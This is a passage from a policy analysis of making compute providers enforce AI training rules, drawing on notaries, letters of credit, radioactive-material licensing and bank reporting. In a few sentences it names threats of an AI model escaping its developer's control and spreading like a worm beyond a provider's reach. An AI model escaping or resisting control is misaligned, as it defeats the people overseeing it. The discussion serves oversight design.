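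Her closest comparison is with online services that scan for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires these services to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government when it scanned, because no law compelled it to. In another case, Facebook needed only to state a business purpose of its own. A compute provider would find it harder to claim such a purpose, since there is no public sign that the big cloud companies examine the models their customers train. If they started only because a new law required it, a court could reasonably conclude that they were searching on the government's behalf.

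The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a reason to expect privacy. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like translating a text, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection, for example by requiring police to get a warrant before searching the contents of a phone they seize during an arrest. A developer that pays for confidential computing has taken deliberate steps to keep its work secret.

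Another rule, the third-party doctrine, removes protection from information that people voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied it to the numbers a person dials, which it distinguished from what the person says on the phone. Lu applies the same distinction to a provider's records. Usage metrics, such as the amount of compute a customer bought and the logs of its use, are like the dialed numbers and probably have no protection. Encrypted content such as training data remains protected, like the conversation.

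Her argument is therefore strong against a law that makes providers open customers' files. It is weak against one that makes them check a credential or report excess chip-hours, because those narrower duties use only the unprotected records.

A legal dispute could still arise if a provider's software flags a run as unlicensed training and officials then examine the customer's data without a warrant. In the child-abuse cases, two federal appeals courts held that investigators needed a warrant to open material that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others allowed investigators to open it without one. Officials could avoid the dispute by getting a warrant or by asking the developer to explain the flag.

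Direct regulation raises similar questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the draft's terms for giving evaluators access to developers' information have Fourth Amendment problems. But a developer that receives a demand for information can challenge it in court, whereas it may never learn that its cloud company has looked through its files.

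### Customers that providers refuse or lose

A provider could use a safety duty as an excuse to refuse a customer it competes with. It could also refuse small customers because they aren't worth the cost of vetting. If vetting cost $500,000 per customer, it would add about 0.35% to the cost of the $144 million order, but 25% to the cost of a $2 million order.

Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their measures would cover only providers with large-scale AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. Those limits would protect small customers as long as the threshold stays high, but not a large developer whose main supplier is also its main competitor. A credential would make a false excuse for refusing service easier to expose, but companies can usually decline business without giving a reason, so the law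 would have to require providers to give one.

Customers may also leave for countries with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. They also say oversight duties might make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. The concern is realistic, since Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them in third countries.

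A duty on developers works better in some of these cases. A US regulator can fine an American developer even if it rents its chips in Norway. But a duty on providers works better when a foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States rents chips in Texas, because the provider may be the only company that American officials can easily reach.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 shows what direct enforcement could look like. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models.

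If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend it.

The department would find it hard to convince a judge. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological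 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that this leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not suspending the model.

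Everything described in these accounts falls to developers, evaluators, the Commerce Department or the court, and compute providers have no role. A provider might still have to respect a suspension, because federal injunctions can bind people who know about an order and help someone break it. But that would not require the provider to check anything beforehand.

Suppose an evaluator finishes its assessment on day 60 of the run in the example and takes the full three days to report. If the department then needs five days to prepare its case and the court takes seven to decide, the developer will use another 10.8 million chip-hours, or 15% of the whole run, before the ruling. More importantly, the judge would be deciding whether the model poses an imminent danger. Skipping safety duties would not be enough to meet that test, so this power could not replace the law in the example, which forbids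 the run until the developer has met those duties.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answering some of the criticism. Cimino says that a court should act quickly in an emergency, and that the draft would let the court halt a laboratory's internal use of a model as well as a public release. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward. He points out that under occupational safety law, officials can get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer.

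One reason to make suspension difficult, however, is distrust of the executive branch. Bullock says in Mowshowitz's earlier post that it might make sense to limit emergency shutdown powers if one doesn't trust the executive to use them responsibly. The same distrust counts against provider enforcement. Officials who wanted to punish a developer could quietly press its cloud company to find a problem, whereas a judge would have to give reasons and the developer could appeal.

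The text of Anthropic's leaked bill may change. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim says the leaked version would have stopped state courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks.

Rival bills also regulate the developer. The House's FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the act's strictest duties would apply to roughly five companies. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Energy Department for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill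 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would have to hand over code, training data and model files on request, and would face steep daily fines for violations.

The government has already stopped a developer's models without going through a cloud company. When it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic itself blocked access for all users, as the Cato Institute describes. This shows that direct orders can work quickly on a developer that obeys them, but it isn't evidence that they would work on a developer that refuses.

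### Making providers more trustworthy

One remedy that supporters of provider enforcement can propose for conflicts of interest is a separate compliance unit to run the checks, with its own budget and direct contact with the regulator. The provider could forbid sales staff and AI researchers to instruct the unit, and the unit could keep a rival's information away from the provider's own AI teams. The unit would still belong to a company that profits from the customer, so this remedy works best when the unit has little discretion, as in a credential check.

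Spot checks would make cheating riskier. If five companies each trained two frontier models a year, inspectors could cover every run with one visit about every five weeks. Opponents can fairly ask why such a regulator would need providers at all. One answer is that inspectors have to know where the runs are, and providers can tell them when someone rents a large cluster. This matters particularly for new developers. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill covers a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up whose only large expense was the $144 million order would fall below both limits, but its provider would notice the order.

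Microsoft proposed licensing compute providers, but the threat of withdrawing a licence is weaker than it sounds. Withdrawing the whole licence of one of the three largest cloud companies would disrupt thousands of customers that have nothing to do with AI, and the company would know that the regulator was unlikely to do it. The threat would be more believable if large AI clusters had a separate licence.

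Supporters would apply the same rule to in-house compute and have auditors compare the developer's usage records with the electricity supplier's meter, which the developer doesn't control. If a developer reported that half its chips were idle while its data center drew nearly full power, inspectors would have good reason to visit. This brings back much of the direct inspection that opponents wanted, but it prevents a developer from escaping the rules by buying its own data center.

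### Stopping a run when the developer won't

Direct enforcement is weakest when a developer ignores an order. A court can impose fines, but a company that expects to make billions from a model may prefer to pay them while it finishes training. If the company rents its chips, the provider can cut off its access the same day.

A provider could carry out a court's or regulator's order to stop a developer without having to check credentials or watch for warning signs. The law could require the provider to act only if the developer did not comply with the order. The provider would need the same protection from forged notices and lawsuits as under a credential check. Someone who opposes every other duty for providers could consistently accept this one.

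Enforcement by a provider is most needed when a developer has lost control of its model, one of the three dangers listed in Anthropic's bill. Ordering the developer to shut the model down may then achieve nothing, even if the developer is willing. Heim and colleagues say that a provider acting as an enforcer could disable uncontrollable AI systems, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. But the provider could switch off only the machines it owns, so it could not stop copies that had already spread to someone else's.

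## Notaries, letters of credit and radioactive materials: how narrow checks hold up

For decades, notaries, banks and sellers of radioactive material have done work comparable to checking a credential without judging what lies behind it. Selling radioactive material is the closest match to the 30,000-chip order, because the seller must confirm that the buyer holds a government licence before supplying something dangerous. US investigators have also gone undercover three times to test whether they could fool the sellers.

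### Two kinds of notary

A notary in the United States confirms who is signing a document and that the person is signing willingly. In California, the signer appears before the notary and shows identification, and the notary records the event in a journal. For a deed to a house, the signer also leaves a thumbprint. The notary does not have to understand the deed, and the certificate carries a printed notice that the notary has not verified the deed's truth, accuracy or validity.

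A civil-law notary, common in continental Europe and Latin America, also examines whether the transaction is legal and advises both sides. German law requires a notary for every sale of land. The notary must find out what the parties want, explain the legal consequences and word the contract clearly. If the purpose is plainly illegal or dishonest, the notary must refuse. But if the contract's validity is doubtful and the parties insist on going ahead, the notary records in the document that they were warned.

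| | California notary | German notary |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms | Identity and willingness to sign | Also legality, and that the parties understand the contract |
| Training | A six-hour course and an exam | A law degree, two state exams and usually about three years as a trainee notary |
| Liability | For the notary's own misconduct or neglect, backed by a $15,000 bond | Also for bad advice or drafting, backed by insurance of at least €500,000 per claim |
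| Cost | At most $15 per signature | A few thousand euros for a €500,000 house |

If an elderly owner misunderstands a contract and signs away her house for a tenth of its value, a California notary could do everything correctly and never notice. A German notary would have to raise the problem, because such a lopsided sale may be void. But this protection depends on years of legal training, and it covers only legal questions, not the condition of the house.

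Even a narrow check is worth little if the checker skips it. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large American mortgage companies had signed thousands of foreclosure affidavits without checking the facts in them, and that some notaries had certified signatures they had not witnessed. Notaries who followed the rules could have prevented the improper certifications but not the unchecked affidavits, since an employee can willingly sign a false statement in front of a notary.

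The German notary is a poor precedent for making cloud companies review safety cases, because the notary is an expert in the matter under review and cloud companies are not. The California notary is a better precedent for a credential check, but California bars notaries from acting in transactions in which they have a direct financial interest, and a compute provider always has one. The provider also has to watch a customer for 100 days rather than witness a single signature.

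### The apostille

An apostille is a certificate that lets officials in one country trust a signature from another. More than 120 countries accept apostilles under a 1961 treaty. Suppose a woman born in Ohio wants to marry in Italy. The Italian registrar wouldn't recognize an Ohio official's signature, so Ohio's secretary of state attaches an apostille to her birth certificate. The apostille confirms that the signature is genuine, that the signer held the stated office and that any seal is authentic, but not that the date of birth is correct.

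People who buy degrees from fake universities exploit this limit. The buyer swears before a notary that the diploma is genuine, the notary certifies the buyer's signature, and the state certifies the notary's. Both certifications are accurate even though the degree is fake. An AI developer could similarly mislead the public by advertising permission for one training run as official proof that its model is safe.

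The treaty also requires each issuing authority to keep a register, so that anyone who receives an apostille can ask the authority whether it is real. Many authorities now answer these requests online.

Unlike a compute credential, an apostille leaves time for further checks. The Italian registrar still reads the birth certificate, and an employer can still find out whether the university exists. Once a provider accepts a developer's credential, the chips start running, so somebody must examine the developer beforehand.

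### Paying for goods the bank never sees

With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay a seller who presents specified documents. Suppose a German importer agrees to buy $2 million of coffee from an exporter in Vietnam. The importer's bank issues a credit that requires an invoice, a bill of lading (the shipping company's receipt for the goods) and a certificate from a named inspection firm that the coffee is at most 12.5% moisture. The exporter ships the coffee and presents the documents. If the documents meet the credit's terms, the bank pays the exporter and collects the money from the importer.

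Most such credits follow UCP 600, a set of International Chamber of Commerce rules in effect since 2007. Under these rules, the bank examines only the documents and does not inspect the coffee. It has at most five banking days to decide whether the documents appear on their face to comply. A clerk who knows nothing about coffee can see whether the certificate comes from the named firm and gives a moisture figure of 12.5% or less. If the figure is 12.9%, or the certificate only describes the moisture as "satisfactory", the bank can refuse to pay. The bank could not have produced the certificate itself and is not responsible for its accuracy.

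UCP 600 also limits the effect of vague drafting. If a credit sets a condition without naming a document that would prove it, the bank disregards the condition. If the credit asks for a certificate from a "competent" or "independent" inspector, the bank accepts one from anybody except the seller. A compute law could similarly have providers disregard any condition about something the register does not record.

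A bank that refuses documents presented under a letter of credit must list every discrepancy in a single notice, and it loses the right to refuse if it misses the deadline. Under a similar rule, a compute provider would have to tell a rejected developer everything it needs to correct, and a provider that competes with the developer could not keep raising new objections.

The introduction to UCP 600 cites surveys in which banks rejected about 70% of documents on first presentation because of discrepancies. Buyers commonly waive the errors because they want the goods. A compute provider should not be able to waive errors in a credential, because the credential protects the public rather than the provider. The issuer would therefore have to correct misspelled names and wrong site addresses quickly.

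The importer also has a strong reason to choose a reliable inspection firm, because bad coffee will lose the importer money. The importer may recover little from the firm, whose standard terms often cap liability at a small multiple of the fee. But the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no say in who issues the developer's credential, and their losses could far exceed the value of the contract.

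### When the checker knows about a fraud

In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), a New York court ruled that a bank is not bound to pay a seller it knows is committing fraud, even though the bank does not otherwise consider the goods. Sztejn had agreed to buy bristles from a company in India, and Schroder had issued the letter of credit. According to his complaint, the seller filled 50 crates with cow hair and rubbish and then obtained a bill of lading for bristles. Sztejn asked the court to block payment. The bank collecting the money for the seller asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the documents complied with the letter of credit and that the contents of the crates were legally irrelevant.

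The court let the case go ahead. Assuming the allegations were true, it held that a fraudulent seller cannot rely on the separation between documents and goods if the bank learns of the fraud before it pays. Poor-quality bristles would not have been enough, because disputes over quality were for the buyer and seller to settle.

American states later wrote this exception into their commercial codes. If a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, a bank acting in good faith may pay or refuse, but it must pay certain innocent parties, such as another bank that has already honored the credit in good faith. A buyer who wants to prevent payment must persuade a court. English law is stricter with buyers. In 1982 the House of Lords held that a bank should have paid despite a false date on the bill of lading, because the seller had not known that someone working for a loading broker had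 put it there to hide a late shipment.

A similar exception could cover the engineer who hears that a developer doctored its interim test results. The provider would have no duty to investigate rumors, but it could not rely on the credential once it had clear evidence of fraud. A bank may choose whether to refuse payment, but a provider with the same choice would be tempted to keep a customer worth $144 million, so the law should require it to send the evidence to the credential's issuer.

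The comparison with letters of credit is weaker on how fraud comes to light. Sztejn, the buyer, stood to lose his money, so he went to court. If a developer falsifies a virology test, nobody outside the company may learn of it until someone misuses the model. A compute law would therefore need audits and whistleblower protection to expose fraud, as the buyer does with a letter of credit.

### Selling radioactive material

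Companies and hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilize instruments and find flaws in welds. A buyer in the United States generally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 states that have taken over most of this licensing. Before a sale, the seller, who also holds a licence, must verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. The seller does not have to judge whether the buyer will use the material safely.

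The rule, 10 CFR 30.41, dates from 1973 and last changed in 1978. eCFR's *Transfer of byproduct material* lists five ways a seller can comply. The seller can read a copy of the buyer's licence or accept the buyer's written statement that a licence exists. In an emergency, the seller can accept an oral statement if the buyer confirms it in writing within 10 days. The seller can also consult a service that compiles official records, or ask the issuer if the other methods aren't readily available or if it wants to double-check.

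More dangerous quantities require a stricter check. An international scale sorts these quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. Category 3 begins at the amount that could permanently injure someone, and category 2 at ten times that amount. For categories 1 and 2, NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to check the buyer's licence with the issuer or through the NRC's online License Verification System. If neither is reachable in an emergency, the seller can rely on the buyer's written statement, but must confirm it by the end of the next business day. For category 3, a copy of the licence is still enough.

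### The undercover tests

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, have repeatedly exploited the weaker rule. In the first of the three purchase tests, described by Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) in *Nuclear Security*, they invented a company, applied to the NRC by mail and received a genuine licence in about four weeks. Woodward (2017) reports in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* that the licence was for a category 4 quantity. The investigators altered it to remove the limit and faxed it to two suppliers of machines for construction sites. Both offered to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as requested, with a volume discount. Together, the machines would have contained a category 3 quantity.

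One supplier's representative told the investigators that his company compared each order with the limit on the licence but did not check with the NRC. The company did what a credential check requires, but the check failed because the buyer had written the limit. A year earlier, US border inspectors had not questioned a counterfeit NRC document shown to them by GAO investigators, so government officials were no better than sellers at spotting a fake by looking at it.

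For the second test, GAO rented three empty premises and applied for three licences. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials who visited two of the sites became suspicious and granted no licence. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances, and they got a licence for one category 3 source just below the category 2 threshold. They altered the licence, then used the original and the altered version to order one source from each of two sellers. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, acknowledged that GAO could have received double the authorized quantity. For example, category 2 begins at 16 curies for americium-241, so two 15-curie sources would together be well above it. Splitting a training run between two compute providers would exploit the same gap.

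In the third test, the investigators forged licences from images they found on the internet instead of obtaining a real one, as NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* recounts. Two American sellers each accepted a forged copy and shipped a category 3 quantity, which the investigators refused on delivery and sent back. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that a foreign seller, before completing the sale, contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state recognized the forgery and called the FBI, which tracked down GAO's investigators. No US regulation required the seller to check with the state, and it lost the sale by doing so.

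The evidence is limited to six American sales or offers and one foreign seller who asked. Sellers must check a licence with the issuer before selling category 1 or 2 quantities. GAO did not try to buy those quantities for that reason, so its tests do not show how well the stricter rule works. The tests show that a copy of a licence is easy to fake. Checking with the issuer would probably have exposed the altered limit in 2007, the altered licence in 2016 and the forgeries in 2022. It would not have revealed that the companies in the first two tests were fake, because a regulator had licensed them.

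### What changed, and what did not

Regulators have mostly improved how they issue licences. *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (Government Executive, 2008) reports the panel's conclusion that the investigators had known in 2007 exactly how the NRC would process their application, because the agency had published its steps. The NRC suspended the licensing program after the first test and promised to visit or meet every new applicant (NRC, 2007). It tightened the procedure in 2019, and officials must now visit every unknown applicant in person before granting a licence.

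The check by sellers has hardly changed. In 2016 GAO recommended that sellers confirm every category 3 licence with the issuer. The NRC's staff advised against this in 2017, but the commissioners ordered a rule in December 2021. After the third test, while staff worked on the rule, the NRC reminded sellers of their existing duties. The draft rule then failed in a two-to-two decision by the commissioners, dated March 8, 2024 (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2022 Commission Papers*). As of March 2026, GAO had seen no further action. The NRC had also postponed work on QR codes and other security features for its licences, and now expects to finish that work in early 2027.

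In April 2026 the NRC proposed to relax other security rules for categories 1 and 2, for instance by dropping weekly checks that category 2 material is still in place. None of the eight changes listed in NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would affect the duty to query the issuer. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026), the agency proposed in October to let people hold larger quantities of some materials without a specific licence. These quantities are far smaller than category 3.

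The NRC's main defense is that category 3 material isn't dangerous enough to justify stricter checks. In 2007 it compared the radiation from GAO's hypothetical dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material with explosives, to that of a CAT scan. In 2022 its officials told GAO that they could immediately order sellers to telephone the issuer but saw no sufficient basis for doing so. GAO objects that the NRC counts only prompt deaths and immediate radiation injuries. GAO expects that such a bomb could cause hundreds of deaths during evacuations and billions of dollars in economic damage. A 2019 accident at the University of Washington cost $156 million, although it involved less than a category 3 quantity.

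If the NRC is right about the danger, a weak check may be good enough. That defense would not apply to compute, because the law would cover only orders big enough to worry the legislature. The long delay also suggests that a compute law should require providers to check with the issuer from the start, rather than accept copies and rely on a later rule to fix the problem.

### When a narrow check works

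Asking the issuer helps only if the issuer has complete records. In 2022, according to GAO, 30 states did not enter their category 3 licences in the NRC's system, so a seller would have had to contact those states directly. A compute register should be much easier to complete, because there may be only a handful of frontier training runs a year, whereas the United States had about 22,000 radioactive-material licences in 2007.

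The checker also needs an authorized scope it can compare with the order. Radioactivity is measured in curies, a clear unit, but NRC officials still consider a fully automated check impractical because a computer would have to calculate how much more each buyer may hold, given what it already has. That calculation is simpler with chip-hours. But a compute register would have to deduct each order immediately, whereas sellers of the more dangerous radioactive material have until the end of the next business day to record a transaction in the NRC's tracking system.

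When a seller only confirms that a licence is valid, someone else has to judge whether the buyer should hold it. For radioactive material, that is the official who visits the site, and in 2016 two out of three visits stopped a fake company. The comparison with compute is weakest here, because an AI issuer would have to decide whether a model is safe using tests that experts still dispute. An inspector of radioactive material can see that an office is empty, and physicists know how much cesium will injure a person. A seller's success at confirming radioactive licences therefore would not show that anyone could issue a sound AI licence.

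A compute provider should also have to check with the issuer whenever it has specific evidence that a credential is false. The radioactive-materials rule lets a seller with doubts do this but does not require it, so the foreign seller that exposed the forgery acted voluntarily and against its own interest. The provider's duty would be narrower than a bank's duty to report possible money laundering, which extends to customers whose documents are in order.

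A compute law should not copy the NRC's exemption for transfers within the same organization. A hospital that moves a radioactive source between departments already holds it lawfully, but an AI company that supplies its own chips may not have approval for what it runs on them.

A forgery discovered late would do less harm with compute, because the provider can still cut off the rest of the run. A seller of radioactive material that spots a forgery the day after delivery can only call the authorities.

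## Banks: what happens when a non-expert answers for a customer's compliance

A seller of radioactive material meets its duty by checking the buyer's licence. US law also requires banks to monitor what customers do with their money and report anything that looks like crime. Banks are not expert investigators, but they can face enormous penalties for missing something. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Banks therefore provide decades of evidence on how liability affects checkers with limited knowledge. Egan and Heim modelled their scheme for compute providers on bank rules.

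### Identifying, relying and reporting

Before opening an account, a bank must generally obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires procedures that let the bank form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of each customer. The bank must also check whether the customer appears on official lists of terrorists.

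If the customer is a company, the bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who runs it. The bank must verify their identities, but not the owners' stakes. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), it can accept the ownership information the company provides unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. A November 2026 proposal would also let banks get ownership details from third parties if the customer certifies them, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains.

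Sometimes another institution has already identified the customer. Suppose a woman has a brokerage account and wants a bank account too. Under 31 CFR 1020.220(a)(6), the bank can rely on the broker's check of her passport if it meets three conditions:

- The reliance is reasonable in the circumstances.
- The broker must by law run its own anti-money-laundering program, and a federal regulator supervises it.
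- The broker signs a contract to certify every year that it runs the program and will carry out the bank's identification checks.

If the bank meets these conditions, examiners don't blame it for the broker's mistakes. It could not rely on a law firm this way, because no federal financial regulator supervises law firms. The arrangement covers only identification, so the bank must still monitor her account itself.

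Monitoring leads to the hardest duty, which is reporting suspicious activity. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares them with investigators. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer is trying to evade reporting rules. It normally has 30 days to file the report. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can break the law by overlooking warning signs. Banks must also report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they seem suspicious.

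### Check cashers and money transmitters

Money-services businesses cash checks, exchange currency or send money abroad. Many must register with FinCEN and hold a state licence. *Feds Issue Guidance and Advisory on Money Services Businesses* (CU Times, 2005) reported that regulators were worried that banks had stopped serving these businesses because of the legal risks.

Regulators tried to reassure the banks that April. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Providing Banking Services to Money Services Businesses* (2005) said a bank had to identify the business, confirm its federal registration, confirm any state licence, find out whether it was acting as another company's agent, and make a basic assessment of its risk. The bank could accept the official acknowledgment letter as proof of registration or, if the letter hadn't arrived, a copy of the customer's own registration form.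 The form was weak evidence because anyone can fill one in, though FinCEN also published a list of registered businesses.

The regulators said they did not expect banks to act as "de facto regulators" of these businesses and did not hold banks responsible for their customers' compliance. A bank that discovered an unlicensed customer was supposed to report it, but did not have to close the account. It could also open a new account for a business that had failed to register. A compute law could not similarly let providers serve developers that lack approval, because its purpose is to keep chips from those developers.

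The risk assessment made the reassurance less convincing. A grocer who cashed payroll checks needed little attention, but a company that wired money to high-risk countries might need a lot. For riskier customers, the bank might review their anti-money-laundering programs, read their procedures for screening employees or visit their offices. The guidance did not require these steps for every customer, so the bank had to decide how many were enough, and an examiner could later disagree.

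Some of the monitoring was simpler. If a money transmitter told its bank that it specialized in Latin America and then began regularly sending money elsewhere, the bank could see the mismatch without judging the company's whole compliance program. Heim and colleagues propose a similar check, comparing a developer's stated plan with its actual usage.

Banks kept closing accounts, and in November 2014 FinCEN issued another statement, warning them not to drop money-services businesses as a group. GAO surveyed banks and estimated in a 2018 report that 80% of those near the US border with Mexico, give or take 11 percentage points, had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. An estimated 80% had also limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew closer attention from regulators.

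The survey covered all kinds of customers, not only money-services businesses, and some of the closures were probably justified. But a bank can have good reason to drop a customer it believes is honest. If a check casher's account earns the bank $3,000 a year and monitoring it costs $5,000, the bank loses money on it even with no risk of a fine. The unskilled provider in the earlier liability example refused all its customers because it couldn't tell which ones were unsafe, and banks may have that problem too.

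### Licensed by a state, illegal under federal law

Banks had a harder job with cannabis businesses. Federal law prohibited marijuana, but by February 2014, 20 states and the District of Columbia had legalized some of the trade. The Justice Department had told prosecutors to focus on eight priorities, such as preventing sales to minors, keeping profits from cartels and stopping shipments to states where the drug was still illegal.

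FinCEN's *BSA Expectations Regarding Marijuana-Related Businesses* (2014) explained how a bank could serve a state-licensed business. The bank should verify the licence with the state and could rely on what the state told it. But it should also read the licence application, learn what activity was normal for the business, and watch for bad publicity and warning signs in the account. It then had to choose among three kinds of report.

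| Report | When the bank files it |
|---|---|
| Marijuana Limited | It reasonably believes that the business obeys state law and raises none of the eight concerns |
| Marijuana Priority | It reasonably believes that the business breaks state law or raises one of the concerns |
| Marijuana Termination | It closes the account to keep its own anti-money-laundering program effective |

A bank had to report even a marijuana dispensary that followed every state rule, because federal law treated the dispensary's income as the proceeds of crime.

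The bank could find some of the warning signs in its own records, such as cash deposits from outside the state. To spot others, it had to know the local cannabis market, such as whether a shop earned much more than its competitors, or the state's rules on how close a shop could be to a school. FinCEN admitted that a bank "may not always be well-positioned to determine" which label applied. It gave the example of banks that dealt with the business only indirectly, such as through its landlord, and let them omit the label.

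The industry disliked the guidance. Clair wrote in *Guidance on BSA Expectations for Marijuana-Related Businesses...DOA*, a post for a credit-union association, that nobody had anything nice to say about it. Hunton's *Risk of Banking Marijuana Related Businesses* called financial institutions "the new line of defense" and warned that they might need to hire more analysts.

In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memo that had set the eight priorities. FinCEN kept its reporting system, so banks went on sorting customers by priorities the Justice Department had dropped. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the department to speed up marijuana's move to a less restricted legal category, but that move would not by itself make state-licensed shops legal under federal law.

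In the early 2020s, FinCEN counted roughly 700 banks and credit unions serving the industry, fewer than one in ten. It is hard to tell how many of the others stayed away because of the reports and how many because they feared prosecution. A compute provider could fear prosecution too if one government issued the credential and another could still punish the provider for relying on it. To remove that fear, the provider's safe harbor would have to bind every authority that could bring a case.

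### Why heavier fines can make reports less useful

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) models a bank that must decide whether to report a payment. The bank pays to monitor the payment and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and investigates reported payments more thoroughly. If it proves that an unreported payment was laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

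Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank will suspect 90 of the laundered payments and 990 of the honest ones. If it reports all 1,080, about 8% of its reports will be correct. If it reports all 10,000 payments, only 1% will be correct, and investigators will know no more than they did without the bank.

The bank's choice depends on the fine. In this example, a payment that looks clean still has a 0.11% chance of being laundering. Suppose also that each report costs $100, monitoring costs $20 per payment and investigators uncover 10% of the laundering in unreported payments. The bank should report a clean-looking payment when

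0.0011 × 0.10 × fine > $100,

or when the fine exceeds about $892,000. A fine below about $34,000, on the other hand, is too small to make monitoring worthwhile. Anything between the two gives the bank a reason to monitor payments and report only the suspicious ones.

Takáts's formulas also show how this range shrinks if the bank has worse judgment. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

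| How often the signal is right | Smallest fine that makes monitoring worthwhile | Fine above which the bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $34,000 | $892,000 |
| 55% | $118,000 | $122,000 |
| 54% | $122,000 | $117,000 |

At 55%, a legislature would have to choose the fine almost exactly right. At 54%, no fine works, because one large enough to make the bank monitor payments would also make it report all of them. A compute provider that had to report unsafe models might well be in this position, since it would know so little about those models.

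Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would widen the range at 55% to between $200,000 and $244,000, and the government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well. He concludes that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government should then investigate more, making a bank that stays silent more likely to be caught. Lawmakers worried about an AI catastrophe would probably raise fines instead.

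However, the model assumes that banks are honest informants. A compute provider that owns shares in a developer has a reason to keep quiet, so a low fine might not be enough to make it report.

### Evidence on defensive reporting

American history roughly fits the model. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. After Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, although customers also became more evasive. Liability clearly did some good at that stage.

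Takáts studied a later period, when FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious-activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the activity was suspicious.

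These are national totals for a few years, so they cannot show that fines caused the decline in prosecutions. The September 2001 attacks may also have changed what investigators worked on.

An Italian study has a stronger design and a more encouraging result. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data on inspections and report quality to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

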